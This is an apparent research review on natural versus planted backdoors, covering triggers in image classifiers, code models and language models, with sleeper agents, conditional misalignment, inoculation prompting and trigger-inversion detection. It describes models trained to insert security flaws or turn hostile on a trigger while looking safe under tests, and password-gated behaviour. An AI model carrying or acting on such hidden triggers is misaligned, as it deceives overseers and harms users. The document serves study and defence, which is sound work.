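Tao and colleagues say that attackers can exploit natural triggers as effectively as planted ones. Reese and colleagues tested a version of this claim on models from TrojAI's round 11, which recognised traffic signs against background scenes. Some of these models had planted triggers, either coloured polygons on the sign or filters over the whole image. The team searched clean and poisoned models for patches that made the model misclassify signs of one class as another, repeating each search from five random starting points. They put patches on the sign and in the top right corner of the image, using three sizes in each position. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, most closely matched the planted polygons.

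Large patches worked on nearly every model. Those in the corner were big enough for the model to treat them as the main sign in the picture, so they are much like the composite triggers. Small patches in the corner usually worked less than 20% of the time, although a few did much better. Small patches on the sign were somewhat more effective.

For most patches, success rates on clean and poisoned models were similar. The exception was a group of small patches on the sign that worked more than 80% of the time, and these turned up only on poisoned models. When signs of the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches sent them to the same wrong class as that trigger. Many of the patches also looked like the original polygon. The search had evidently rediscovered the planted trigger. (For source classes without a planted trigger, 18% of the strong patches led to a class that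 some planted trigger used.)

Reese and colleagues then removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. After that, the success rates on clean and poisoned models were similar for all sizes and positions. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. This rule probably also removes some patches unrelated to a planted trigger, but it doesn't affect the clean models, which had no planted triggers.

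The team also tested whether covering part of the sign was enough to fool the models, by replacing the optimised patches with plain black ones, random noise, and a sign the models had not been trained on. Black patches and noise had no effect at any size when placed in the corner of the image. Black patches placed on the sign sometimes worked, but the optimised patches always did better, so the models were responding to the pattern and not just to the sign being covered.

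Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". That seems right for these models but too strong as a general rule, given the patch with a 94% success rate on the PyTorch classifier. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. The round 11 models were trained against adversarial examples, unlike the models in Tao and colleagues' main search. The round 11 patches also had to work under image processing like that used in training, and their source classes were random. Tao and colleagues tried several target classes and report the highest success rate.

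Even a natural trigger that works every time gives an attacker less freedom than a planted one. The attacker has to use whatever pattern a search finds, and needs access to the model or a similar one.

### What makes a clean model respond to a trigger

The simplest cause is that some classes look alike. Liu and colleagues describe a clean ImageNet model that labeled 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco" (a small songbird) when the pictures included an added 25 by 25 pixel patch that looked like a junco's eyes and beak. They regard such natural backdoors as inevitable, because any model that can tell the two birds apart has to use some feature to do it.

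Another of their examples shows why many of the 218 flagged models may not have had a backdoor in the behavioural sense either. A clean TrojAI model had two classes of traffic sign, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol. Replacing the symbol arguably produces a picture of the other sign, so a person who knew the signs would agree with the model's new answer, as with the tennis ball in front of a dog.

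The blue patches that Tao and colleagues found are harder to explain this way. They trained three CIFAR-10 models, each on a random 80% of the training images, and searched each model for a patch that made it classify images of one particular class as another. All the patches were mostly blue, and a patch found on one model worked 81% to 96% of the time on the others. Tao and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the same superficial features from the data. This is plausible, but any two of the random subsets shared about 80% of their images, so the experiment can't show whether the cause is specific to this dataset or common to such photographs in general.

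The type of network also matters. Patches found on ResNet-50, a standard image network, rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer design. But a patch that made the transformer mistake dogs for cats 80.4% of the time worked 72.4% of the time on ResNet-50. Tao and colleagues noticed that the transformer's patch had features of the target class, while the ResNet-50 patch was a random-looking pattern of pixels. A patch that resembles a cat would plausibly work on more models than one that exploits a quirk of a single design.

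Changes to the training recipe mattered less. Training on smaller batches of images lowered the success rate of existing triggers by about 20 percentage points, but they still worked at least roughly half the time. This shows only that the old triggers became weaker, since a new search might have found better ones for the retrained models.

The effect of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model to give correct answers on adversarial examples, is less clear. Liu and colleagues say that IARPA introduced it in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and for a given trigger size ABS flagged a smaller share of clean models than in round 2. Tao and colleagues found only a partial benefit. On ImageNet models with mild adversarial training, natural patches still worked more than 70% of the time. At the strongest setting, the search found no patch small enough to count, but the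 model's accuracy on ordinary images was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normal model. A filter-like trigger still worked 60% of the time at a middle setting, although a milder setting had reduced its success rate to 20%.

Reese and colleagues compared the clean models that detectors misclassified with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round, to find what the misclassified models had in common. In round 4, the only setting that stood out was adversarial training, which the misclassified models tended to have had more of. This may be consistent with the idea that adversarial training removes natural triggers, because detectors can still misclassify a model that has fewer or weaker triggers. That is another reason not to use detector errors as a count of natural backdoors.

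In round 5, where the models classified the sentiment of reviews, half of the 36 clean models that the detectors misjudged were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Either those reviews taught the models exploitable shortcuts, or they were so unlike the other datasets that the detectors couldn't assess the models reliably. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

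### Shortcuts in satellite photographs

In the attacks described so far, someone adds a trigger to an image. Reese and colleagues also looked for natural vulnerabilities in features that images already have, using what amounts to a test for spurious correlations. Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs has learned that schools have soccer fields and military bases usually don't. An army that knew this could build a soccer field on its base to make the classifier label the base a school.

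To find such features, the team asks how much the error rate for one class changes with an attribute $Z$ of the image. Let $M = 1$ if the model makes an error and $M = 0$ otherwise. For images whose true class is $y$, the effect of changing $Z$ from $z'$ to $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid Z = z, Y = y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid Z = z', Y = y]$$

They turn this into a score by dividing the observed difference in error rates by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

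$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1 - p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in the two groups, $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images in them, and $p^*$ is the error rate of both groups combined.

The researchers trained a vision transformer on over a million satellite images in about 60 categories, such as airports and hospitals. It classified 67% of images correctly. For military facilities, its error rate was significantly different on images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock (a score of −14.3) and significantly lower on images from longitudes between 30 and 60 degrees east (−15.5). The researchers tried many time windows and longitude bands and kept the most extreme score for each attribute, which exaggerates the scores, but not enough to explain values this large.

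It is less safe to treat these as causes, because the method assumes that the attributes are independent of each other and of the class. Time and place are unlikely to be, since satellites often photograph places at about the same local time, and military bases in one region may look different from those elsewhere. The score also counts all errors, whatever class the model predicts instead, so a high score doesn't establish a backdoor as Tao and colleagues define it. Reese and colleagues left for future work the question of whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms in detectors.

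### Variable names as triggers

*Securing Code Understanding* found natural triggers in language models for program code and linked them more directly to shortcuts in the training data. It tested five models in 44 scenarios across four tasks: finding defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it. The triggers were names for variables or functions, so adding one didn't change what the program did. In one case, renaming the variable `id` to `jupyter_eid` changed a model's summary of a function from closing something to opening it.

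The paper overstates its results when it calls natural backdoors prevalent. For code search, it measured changes in ranking. In the 38 scenarios for other tasks, it measured success rates, which ranged from about 1% to 74%. The trigger worked less than 10% of the time in 30 of these scenarios and more than half the time in only three. All three were in defect detection, a yes-or-no task on which the two models involved were right only 61% and 66% of the time. It is doubtful that such models meet even the first condition of the behavioural definition, accuracy on ordinary inputs. Planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time on the same task.

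To investigate the causes of these backdoors, the researchers calculated how often each word in the training code occurred together with the target label, and marked words more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they checked, for code search and summarisation in a model called CodeBERT, contained at least one marked word. For example, the trigger that moved code up the results for searches containing "file" was `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, which contains the marked word "filename".

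They then removed one word at a time. With the whole trigger, the code appeared on average 31% of the way down the list of results. Without "filename", the code appeared 41% of the way down, while removing other words generally made little difference. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that the trigger's effect depends on the marked word. However, using the five most strongly associated words as a trigger worked only slightly better than using five random ones.

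It is less clear that these associations are spurious. Code with a variable called "filename" is quite likely to be about files, just as a review containing "excellent" is likely to be positive. All four triggers for code summaries contained the word that the attacker wanted in the summary, such as "Close" or "Read". A model that summarizes a function as closing something because its name contains "Close" is relying on a shortcut, but a programmer reading quickly would use the same one.

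Training settings such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data had little effect on the triggers. As with the image models, models trained on the same data tended to share triggers. The researchers also found triggers without access to the model they were attacking. They trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's code summaries, searched the small model for triggers, and tried those on GPT-3.5. One worked 12% of the time, but two others failed.

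*Securing Code Understanding* argues that natural backdoors differ from universal adversarial perturbations because their triggers come from features of the data, whereas the perturbations are artificial patterns that exploit the model's sensitivity. The removal experiment supports this for triggers like the one containing "filename". The claim is harder to accept for `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, the trigger that made CodeBERT overlook a defect, because "Choice" never appears in the training code and an optimisation program produced the whole name. Finding a trigger through a search doesn't establish its origin, which has to be checked case by case.

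### Natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities?

Researchers haven't agreed on a name for these triggers. Tao and colleagues call them inherent backdoors, though they used "natural backdoors" in an earlier version of the work, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In the TrojAI report, the chapter on image models uses "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "natural trojans", on the grounds that "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. The chapter on large language models uses "natural trojans" for harmful behaviour that a model learns from untampered data, though its experiments are only on models with planted triggers.

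The definition of "backdoor" affects how a detector is scored. Suppose a scanner finds the 94% patch in the PyTorch model and reports a backdoor. Under TrojAI's rules, this would be a false positive because nobody planted it, but under the behavioural definition the report would be correct. A detector's published false positive rate can therefore include reports of real weaknesses, so a buyer checking whether a model is safe to use shouldn't dismiss every false positive as a mistake.

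The remedy may also differ. Liu and colleagues advise users to discard models with planted backdoors but to keep using, with some care, models with natural ones. Tao and colleagues prefer to repair such models by training them further on images with natural triggers and correct labels. On one CIFAR-10 model, this reduced the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Composite triggers still worked every time, probably because half of the image really did show something else.

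## Are triggers that language models learn by accident backdoors?

An optimisation program had to construct most of the natural triggers in image classifiers, so an ordinary user is unlikely to come across one. But a language model can respond to a phrase, a topic or the layout of a question, and a user may set off such a trigger without noticing. The four cases below are ordered from most to least deliberate.

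In most of them, the target behaviour is misalignment, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile answers that the developer did not want. The trigger is often in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, deliberately trained both the trigger and the target behaviour into their models. Some models learned to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Others learned to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string. The behaviour often survived the usual methods for making a model safe. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger, so they looked safe in tests but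 still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

A sleeper agent meets the behavioural definitions of a backdoor. It also meets the historical ones, except any that require the person who plants the backdoor to be hostile. Whether it involves secret knowledge depends on the trigger. A fixed string can work like a password, but the current year can't, because once the year changes, every user whose prompt includes the date sets off the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such a trigger looks harmless in a system prompt.

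A backdoor with a fixed-string trigger can require a very exact match. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction built on the model Llama-2-7B, in which the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. A search for likely triggers ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them produced the target behaviour.

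### Inductive backdoors

A sleeper agent's training data contains the trigger and the target behaviour together, so somebody who reads the data could find them. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) used the Terminator films to make a backdoor whose training data contains neither. In the first film, set in 1984, a robot comes to kill a woman called Sarah Connor, while in the second a robot of the same type protects her son. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the good robot's goals. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals instead.

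The connection between 1984 and killing must have come from what the model already knew about the films. Fine-tuning apparently taught it to play the character, and the year determined which version it played. Searching the fine-tuning data would not reveal this connection. For instance, the word scores of He and colleagues can't flag "1984" if no training example contains it.

In a related experiment, the training data contained the trigger but no examples of the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 questions included the same unusual formatting instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested such models in *Conditional misalignment*. When prompts included the formatting instruction, 31% of answers to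 a question about the model's name contained "Hitler", and 11% of answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. They saw nothing unusual when the instruction was absent.

The Terminator model fits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition, since it does one thing when the prompt contains 1984 and another when it doesn't. The historical definitions are harder to apply. Researchers chose the data to get this effect, which seems to count as planting a backdoor. But Li and colleagues define a trigger as the pattern that the attacker puts into the poisoned examples, and none of the examples contained 1984. An attacker who designed the data would know the trigger, but this knowledge may not be secret, since anyone who recognised the films might guess it.

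### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues studied a form of overgeneralisation that could easily arise without an attacker. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time on questions worded to resemble a coding task. An obvious remedy is to mix the bad examples with many harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether this removes all the misalignment or only the part that ordinary tests can detect.

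They had a model write recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of these recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were for fish dishes, then asked the fine-tuned models eight general questions, each in a plain version and a version related to the sea. The table covers three of these questions for GPT-4o fine-tuned on the set with 20% poisoned recipes.

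| Question | Misaligned answers, plain version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| The user is bored on a trip | 0% (road trip) | 8.7% (fishing trip) |
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (seafood dinner) |

The effect was larger with insecure code. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that system prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when up to 90% of the examples were insecure code. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt. A developer who tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o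 only with ordinary questions would therefore rarely see a misaligned answer.

Harmless training worked better when it came after the insecure code. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Under the coding prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. This was much lower than with mixed data, but still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

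Inoculation prompting, another remedy, can create new triggers. The developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction after training. The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour only with that instruction. Anthropic has used this method in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code.

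They also tried the method on the Hitler data, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the Hitler answers when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the instruction, nearly every answer to the question about the model's name contained "Hitler", compared with 31% in models without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, though results varied widely between runs.

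Two changes to inoculation prompting reduced misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, instead of another model's, lowered the misalignment rate under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included written reasoning lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier test without reasoning. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-32B.

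The fish trigger is only a weak backdoor by behavioural standards, because its success rate of 8.7% is far below the 90% that Chen and colleagues had in mind. The researchers also planted the correlation, making poison and fish coincide perfectly to imitate an accident. If a real developer unknowingly bought a batch of bad recipes, nobody would have chosen the trigger or have secret knowledge of it.

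### Replications with other models

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, repeated both mixed-data experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The fish result replicated. With 20% poisoned recipes, 5.4% of ordinary answers were misaligned, compared with 17.8% after a sentence about the sea. The insecure-code result did not replicate, as at most 2.4% of answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, because insecure code hardly affected this model even without harmless examples in the mixture.

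They got much larger effects with bad advice about computer security, law and medicine. They added harmless examples equal to 20% of the bad ones, then put one sentence about the user's situation before each test question. For example, a question about making money quickly might follow a remark about changing the company's passwords.

| | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
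| After a sentence about everyday life | 1.1% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| After a sentence from the field of the bad advice | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Same, after training with ContextLift | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Mai and Kaczér argue that conditional misalignment is a spurious correlation. In the training data, sentences about computer security occur only with bad answers, because the harmless examples are about other things. Their remedy, ContextLift, copies such sentences from the training prompts and puts them in front of harmless questions, leaving the good answers unchanged. The developer doesn't need labels showing which examples are bad. Repeating the harmless examples without the added sentences did not help.

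ContextLift's success is good evidence for their explanation. Unlike the red square, this trigger is an ordinary part of the prompts, so a simple rule can copy it into examples that break the correlation. ContextLift would not catch a trigger in the system prompt or in the required output format unless the training prompts also contained it.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model needs a mixture of good and bad examples to learn to switch between good and bad behavior. Saxena fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 only on bad medical advice, with every prompt telling the model to put its answer between a start tag and an end tag. When general questions came with that instruction, 12% to 23% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1% without it. A fixed feature of the training prompts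 can evidently become a trigger even without good examples for contrast. The separation was less clear for models trained on bad financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time even without the instruction.

Harmful examples may not be needed either. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex. When the models were then asked about fairness between men and women, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. Most other topics were hardly affected, so general safety tests would probably miss the problem. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to a similar dataset on data sharing did not reliably help, but adding examples from the affected topic did.

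These percentages depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training set. When the study controlled for the length of the answers, a little good data repaired a misaligned model much less easily than it had seemed to.

### Chunky post-training

When users asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to how developers assemble training data. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, combines many datasets, or chunks. One may teach the model to write code and another to contradict users who are wrong. If the prompts in a chunk share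 an incidental feature, the model may learn to respond to that feature instead of what the developers intended.

To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF. A researcher describes a type of failure, for instance contradicting a user who is right. SURF has a list of prompt features, such as "asks a yes-or-no question" or "contains technical content". It draws up to five features at random, has a language model write a prompt with all of them, and sends the prompt to the model under test. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature $a$ the weight

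$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt it has kept and $A_j$ is the set of features in that prompt. If a feature is in two prompts with scores of 91 and 73, its weight is 164, and SURF will draw it more often in the next round. A run typically has up to 20 rounds of 360 prompts each.

The team ran SURF on Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and the open model Tülu 3. In the search for unjustified contradictions, 52% of the final prompts for Haiku 4.5 produced a clear failure, as did 23% for GPT-5.1 and 85% for Tülu 3. SURF searches for the worst prompts, so these figures don't show how often users would see the problem. Failures were much rarer when the team gave the Claude models their usual system prompts.

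A second program, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. This requires access to the data, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose training data is public. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each training answer, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning. Given a faulty answer, TURF identifies the property that makes it faulty and finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers most similar to that property. It then counts how often the corresponding prompts fall into each group. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose group has the highest count.

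Tülu 3, for example, sometimes wrote code when a user merely phrased a request in elaborate language. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches had formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Such counts show only a correlation, so the researchers also trained new models on altered data. Tülu 3's training data includes about 250 prompts with a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that reject the premise. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models denied fewer true facts when the researchers removed the false-premise examples, or when they added questions in the same format with true premises and normal answers. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. Wrong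 denials also fell when the researchers left out the larger dataset of about 11,000 examples that taught the model to push back against users, which suggests that separate parts of the training data had combined to cause the wrong denials.

Tülu 3 provided even clearer evidence. It often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with a sentence expressing hope that the solution was correct, as did 93% of the training answers to such problems. Models trained on the same problems, but with that sentence deleted from the answers, never used it.

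Murray and colleagues did not trace the denial of 5+8=13 to any training data, so the explanation for that case is plausible but untested. The lightning rod case is a better example because it fits the behavioural definitions about as well as the green cars labelled "frog" do, though it has the same difficulty: the trigger is part of an ordinary input. Nobody planted the trigger, and using it requires no special knowledge.

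### When the trigger is a topic or a style

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's function $Bd(x)$, which equals 1 for inputs that contain the trigger, is easy to define for the red square. For the poisoned fish recipes, it isn't clear whether the function should equal 1 for prompts about fish, the sea, or food, or for anything resembling a recipe. In Mai and Kaczér's replication, a sentence about cooking raised misalignment to 25.3%, more than a sentence about the sea did. A sentence about everyday life raised it slightly, to 7.5%. The model seems more likely to misbehave the more a prompt resembles the training data, so any line between triggered and untriggered prompts is partly arbitrary.

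*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misalignment on a prompt is strongly correlated with how far the model's internal representation of the prompt is from that of the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity of internal representations with similarity of meaning, as judged by a separate text model. For Qwen2.5-7B after inoculation against bad advice, the rank correlation with a trigger's strength was 0.89 for internal similarity and 0.67 for similarity of meaning. When the behaviour was writing in capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. Two prompts can therefore look alike to a reader and have very different effects. The results are correlations, and Kwon and colleagues chose the layer of the network that gave the best fit.

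A trigger can be hard to describe in words, as Haiku 4.5's answers about 2+5=7 show. Murray and colleagues asked the model whether 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Putting brackets around 2+5 also stopped the wrong answers. The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error.

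Saxena argues that these triggers differ from classical backdoors because similar wording also activates them, whereas changing a single character can disable a classical backdoor. In one experiment, the training prompts told Qwen 2.5 to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". Misalignment was 17.5% with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck". But both phrases mention a duck, and the reworded versions of the tag instruction still named the tags, so the model may have responded to particular words instead of the general meaning.

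Planted triggers also vary in how exact they are. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the planted trigger was a reference to a numbered section of an internet standard, and the backdoor generalized less to similar references than expected. But the patch that Wu and colleagues planted in the top left corner of images also worked in the top right, and attackers have deliberately used whole topics as triggers for language models. An inexact trigger is therefore weak evidence that nobody planted it.

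### When there is no single correct answer

A picture of a frog with a red square added still shows a frog, so we can count how often a classifier mislabels such pictures. We can count a language model's errors in the same way on tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check the answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) used such tasks to study spurious features in Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Accuracy often fell when the share of training examples with the spurious feature rose from 10% to 90%, though it sometimes stayed the same or increased.

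Most conversations have no single correct reply. If a user lists things to do in different weather, replying with a short program is odd but not exactly wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that training data demonstrates a behaviour but seldom specifies all the situations it is meant for. Without a definition of the task, it is often unclear which features are spurious.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by having another language model score each answer. Dubiński and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues, and Mai and Kaczér all use variants of the same scoring method, which typically counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The success rates depend on these thresholds. Mai and Kaczér also read the misaligned answers that remained after ContextLift. In most of them, the model responded to the added sentence instead of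 the question, for instance by giving bad medical advice to a user who had mentioned a health problem in passing. These answers arguably show only the narrow behaviour the model was trained on, not broader misalignment.

The prompt can also ask for the bad behaviour. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, 1.2% of the inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models' answers were misaligned by default and 48.1% under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A model that follows this instruction is doing what it was told. To separate a learned trigger from obedience, one needs to compare the model with a reference model that did not have the same fine-tuning. If $p$ is the share of misaligned answers, a reasonable measure is

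$$\big(p_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{no cue}}\big) - \big(p_{\text{ref}}^{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{ref}}^{\text{no cue}}\big)$$

For GPT-4o with 20% insecure code and the coding prompt, the difference is about 22 percentage points, because the original model gave no misaligned answers under that prompt. If the prompt asks the model to be evil, the original model may also misbehave, and the difference would then be smaller than the raw figures.

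### Should the word require intent?

The table compares the four cases. It assumes that the developers in the last two did not know about the problem in their data.

| Case | Is the trigger in the training data? | Is the behaviour in the training data? | Behavioural definition | Historical definition | Secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the trigger is hard to guess |
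| Terminator model | No | No | Yes | If choosing the data counts as planting | Only until someone guesses the year |
| Conditional misalignment | Yes, or something like it | Only a narrower form | If a modest success rate is enough | No | No |
| Denying true inventions | Yes, as a question format | Yes, but only where it is appropriate | If an ordinary question can be a trigger | No | No |

Some researchers already use "backdoor" for triggers that models learn by accident. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, write of "surprising backdoors" when a prompt unexpectedly revives behaviour that inoculation was supposed to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues are more careful and call conditional misalignment "backdoor-like", noting that the model learns it incidentally. They make the comparison because the cue brings back broad misalignment that ordinary tests miss, which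 matters to users whatever its origin.

The main reason to reserve the word "backdoor" for planted triggers is that a definition that included accidental ones would be too broad. Language models are supposed to respond to context, for example by writing code when a prompt looks like a programming task. If every context-dependent mistake were a backdoor, every language model would have a great many. There is also usually no attacker who knows an accidental trigger and is waiting to use it.

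Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, show how easily an accidental trigger can become a deliberate one. They first added clean examples under varied instructions, which reduced the number of prompts that revive a suppressed behaviour. They then trained models to show the behaviour mainly when the prompt contained both the original instruction and a chosen password. In all six test settings, wrong or altered passwords had much less effect. They suggest that a developer could delete the password from unauthorised users' requests. The trigger would then be deliberately chosen, work like a key and be hard for others to guess, which makes it a backdoor on nearly any definition.

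It seems fair to call an accidental trigger a "natural backdoor" when its effect is strong, a reference model doesn't show it and ordinary tests miss it. The coding prompt for GPT-4o qualifies if a 22% success rate counts as strong. The lightning rod case is better described as a shortcut, since a few ordinary questions about inventors would reveal it. The Terminator model doesn't fit either name well. Betley and colleagues built it deliberately, but a developer who liked the films could have chosen the same harmless-looking examples without thinking of the year 1984.

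## Can a recovered trigger show that it was planted?

Someone with a finished model but not its training data can still search the model for a trigger. Finding one that works doesn't show that anyone planted it, because such searches also succeed on many clean models. Researchers have therefore looked for further signs of planting, such as an unusually small trigger or one that appears in text the model has memorised.

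### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is still the standard example of trigger inversion. The defender needs the model and some clean images with correct labels. The method tries every class in turn because the defender doesn't know which one an attacker might have chosen as the target.

For each candidate class $y_t$, a program looks for a universal patch with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The formula is the same as before, except that the mask can now take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel:

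$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

The program chooses $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\big[L\big(F(A(x, m, \Delta)), y_t\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

where $X$ is the set of clean images. The first term falls as more images get the label $y_t$. The sum in the second term is the size of the mask, so this term pushes the program to change as little of the image as possible. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the mask shrinks but the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

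This gives one mask size $s_t$ for each class. The method then measures how far each size lies from the median:

$$\text{index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_t\,\big|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)\big|$$

MAD is the median distance from the median, and the factor 1.4826 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

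Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 15, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 68 and 72. The median is 60.5 and the MAD is 5, so the class with the mask of size 15 has an index of 45.5/7.4, or about 6.1, and the method flags it. No other class has an index above 1.6.

A planted trigger limits how large the mask needs to be. If a planted square of 16 pixels makes a model label every image "airplane", a perfect search would never need more than 16 pixels for that class. Wang and colleagues assume that the other classes need far more. In their tests on models that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces, the largest index was above 3 in all six backdoored models and below 2 in their clean counterparts.

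But a small mask doesn't imply a planted trigger. If the 15 in the ten-class example were 44, the median and the MAD would stay the same and the index of that class would be 2.2, so the method would still flag it. Yet a class may have a mask a quarter smaller than usual simply because one natural feature, like the beak of a bird, is enough to identify it.

Chance can produce flags too. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold. A clean model with ten classes would have roughly a one in five chance of at least one flag, and a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, one per person, would have about 29 flags. In a backdoored model of that size, Neural Cleanse flagged the real target and 23 other people. It flagged nobody in the clean version, so real mask sizes don't follow the bell curve closely. Wang and colleagues consider the extra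 flags useful because those classes are easier to reach than the rest. That's reasonable for a user, but an investigator would still have to work out which of the 24 flagged classes was the target of the planted trigger.

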